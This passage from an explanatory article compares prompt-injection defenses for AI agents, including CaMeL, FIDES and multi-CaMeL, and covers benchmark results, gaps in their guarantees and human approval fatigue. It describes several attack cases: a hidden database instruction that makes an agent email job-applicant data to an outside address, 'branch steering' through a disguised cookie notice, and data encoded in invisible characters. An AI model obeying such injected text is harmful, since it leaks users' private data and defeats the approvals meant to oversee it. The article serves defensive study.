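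*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a much larger loss. In its rerun of CaMeL, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adapter needed to connect CaMeL to the benchmark may have lowered CaMeL's score. CaMeL also costs more to run because it uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

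Costa and colleagues also tested FIDES with GPT-4o. After removing cases the benchmark had misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. The table gives the share of harmless tasks each completed.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
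| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables therefore recovered some of the tasks lost to the policy checks, except in travel, where the checks blocked little and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

CaMeL also reduces task completion less for newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial-maintenance tasks in which a main agent delegates work to other agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the agent discovered midway that it needed a step its program did not include.

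Researchers also found a security flaw that appears when several CaMeL agents work together. In their demonstration, a main agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a messaging agent to send a colleague a summary. A database record contained a hidden instruction to email the information to an outside address. The instruction did not reach the main agent's planner or the database agent's planner. But the main agent's program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and added the outside email to its plan.

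The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one channel for trusted instructions and another for data. Across the five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The researchers turned off CaMeL's policies, so the experiment tested the fixed plans but not the checks on where data goes.

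*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to prepare for pop-ups and failed clicks that it cannot see, so its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds checks before the program runs, whereas CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call.

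Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES on 20 May in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The release does not show how many companies use FIDES, and Microsoft writes in the same post that most agents in production rely on a defensive system prompt or a hand-written allow-list.

### What the guarantees leave out

Even when the plan is fixed, the information the assistant handles can be false. Hidden text in a customer's email could make the quarantined model report the wrong renewal date, and the assistant would pass on the error without making any unplanned calls. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes a summary come out empty. A policy could require the contents to be trustworthy as well as the plan, but the assistant could then not send any summary of outside email.

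An attacker can also use false information to make an agent follow a harmful branch of a legitimate plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their demonstration, the plan included closing any cookie notice. The attacker disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent's click led to the attacker's site.

These systems also treat whatever reaches the planner as safe. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's message, the system prompt and the tool descriptions can all be trusted. If an employee pastes in a customer's complaint, any instruction hidden in it therefore reaches the planner. A request filled in by a link, as in SearchLeak, would also reach it.

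Policies and labels work only if people set them correctly. If a policy treats all addresses inside the company as safe, a hostile email can make the assistant ask a colleague to approve a fraudulent payment. If a developer marks a document as trustworthy because a filter found nothing wrong, the guarantee is no stronger than the filter. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

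The tracking can have gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes one in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a value to "no", then changes it to "yes" if an untrusted email meets some condition. If the condition is false, the program skips the change and CaMeL leaves the value marked as trusted, even though "no" now reveals that the email did not meet the condition. One such value reveals very little, but a program that repeats the test can reveal more.

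### When human approval helps

Under both the Rule of Two and CaMeL, a person decides when code cannot determine whether an action is safe. How well this works depends on what the person approves. Dongol compares two designs in which a monitor stops an assistant from sending email without an employee's permission. In the first, the employee reads her reply and approves the next use of the email tool. A hidden instruction can then make the model send private data before the reply. The monitor allows this because she has approved one email, then blocks her reply because the approval has been used. In the second, she approves only the exact message she read, so the monitor blocks anything else.

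She also needs to see what she is approving. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker can make the assistant encode data in invisible characters. The application should remove these characters before displaying the message, then send exactly the version it displayed. Long emails are even harder to review through a voice assistant.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code, its coding agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

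Anthropic used the study to justify replacing approval requests with that automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an employee would. But these differences probably do not explain why the same kind of tester did much worse later in a session.

Smaller studies suggest that paying attention is not always enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident even when they missed defects. Some saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps.

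Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Plans may need changing more often than commands do, but it is easier to judge whether a plan matches a request than whether an unfamiliar command is safe. In the staff assistant, the account manager can tell whether a buyer should receive a price list, but she probably cannot tell whether a database query is too broad. Code should therefore check the query, and she should decide whether to send the price list.

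Approval also works better when prompts are rare. If the assistant asks before every tool call, someone who makes twenty requests a day could face a hundred prompts. If policy checks handle known recipients and routine documents, they might see one or two. Microsoft says information-flow control similarly reduces the need for human intervention.

### How much usefulness separation costs

Many employees want an assistant because it can act on incoming mail, such as by dealing with an invoice or following the checklist in a colleague's message. A planner that cannot read the message cannot do this. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require this ability, and FIDES blocks them by design.

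CaMeL's benefit may also be shrinking as models improve. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Adding CaMeL therefore prevented no further attacks, and the model completed fewer tasks.

The loss depends heavily on the type of task. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of actions depended on the content of the data in 44% of the banking tasks but only 5% of the office tasks, which are closer to what the staff assistant does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise expect an email assistant to lose little by following a fixed plan. FIDES lost more than 5% of the office tasks, but many of its failures came from GPT-4o misusing the variables, which stronger models do less often.

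GPT-5.5's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model tested. An assistant that summarises public web pages may not need strict separation, since an attacker would gain little. If the same assistant can open HR records and send email, strict separation is reasonable even though it prevents the assistant from doing some tasks.

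The company can also use different designs for different jobs. The assistant can answer HR questions through fixed queries, in sessions that contain no outside text. It can summarize customers' email in sessions that cannot send anything. It can follow a fixed plan when it writes replies, with the account manager approving the final text. If she wants the assistant to do what a customer's email asks, she has to read the email and type the request in her own words, because pasting it would also give the planner the hidden text.
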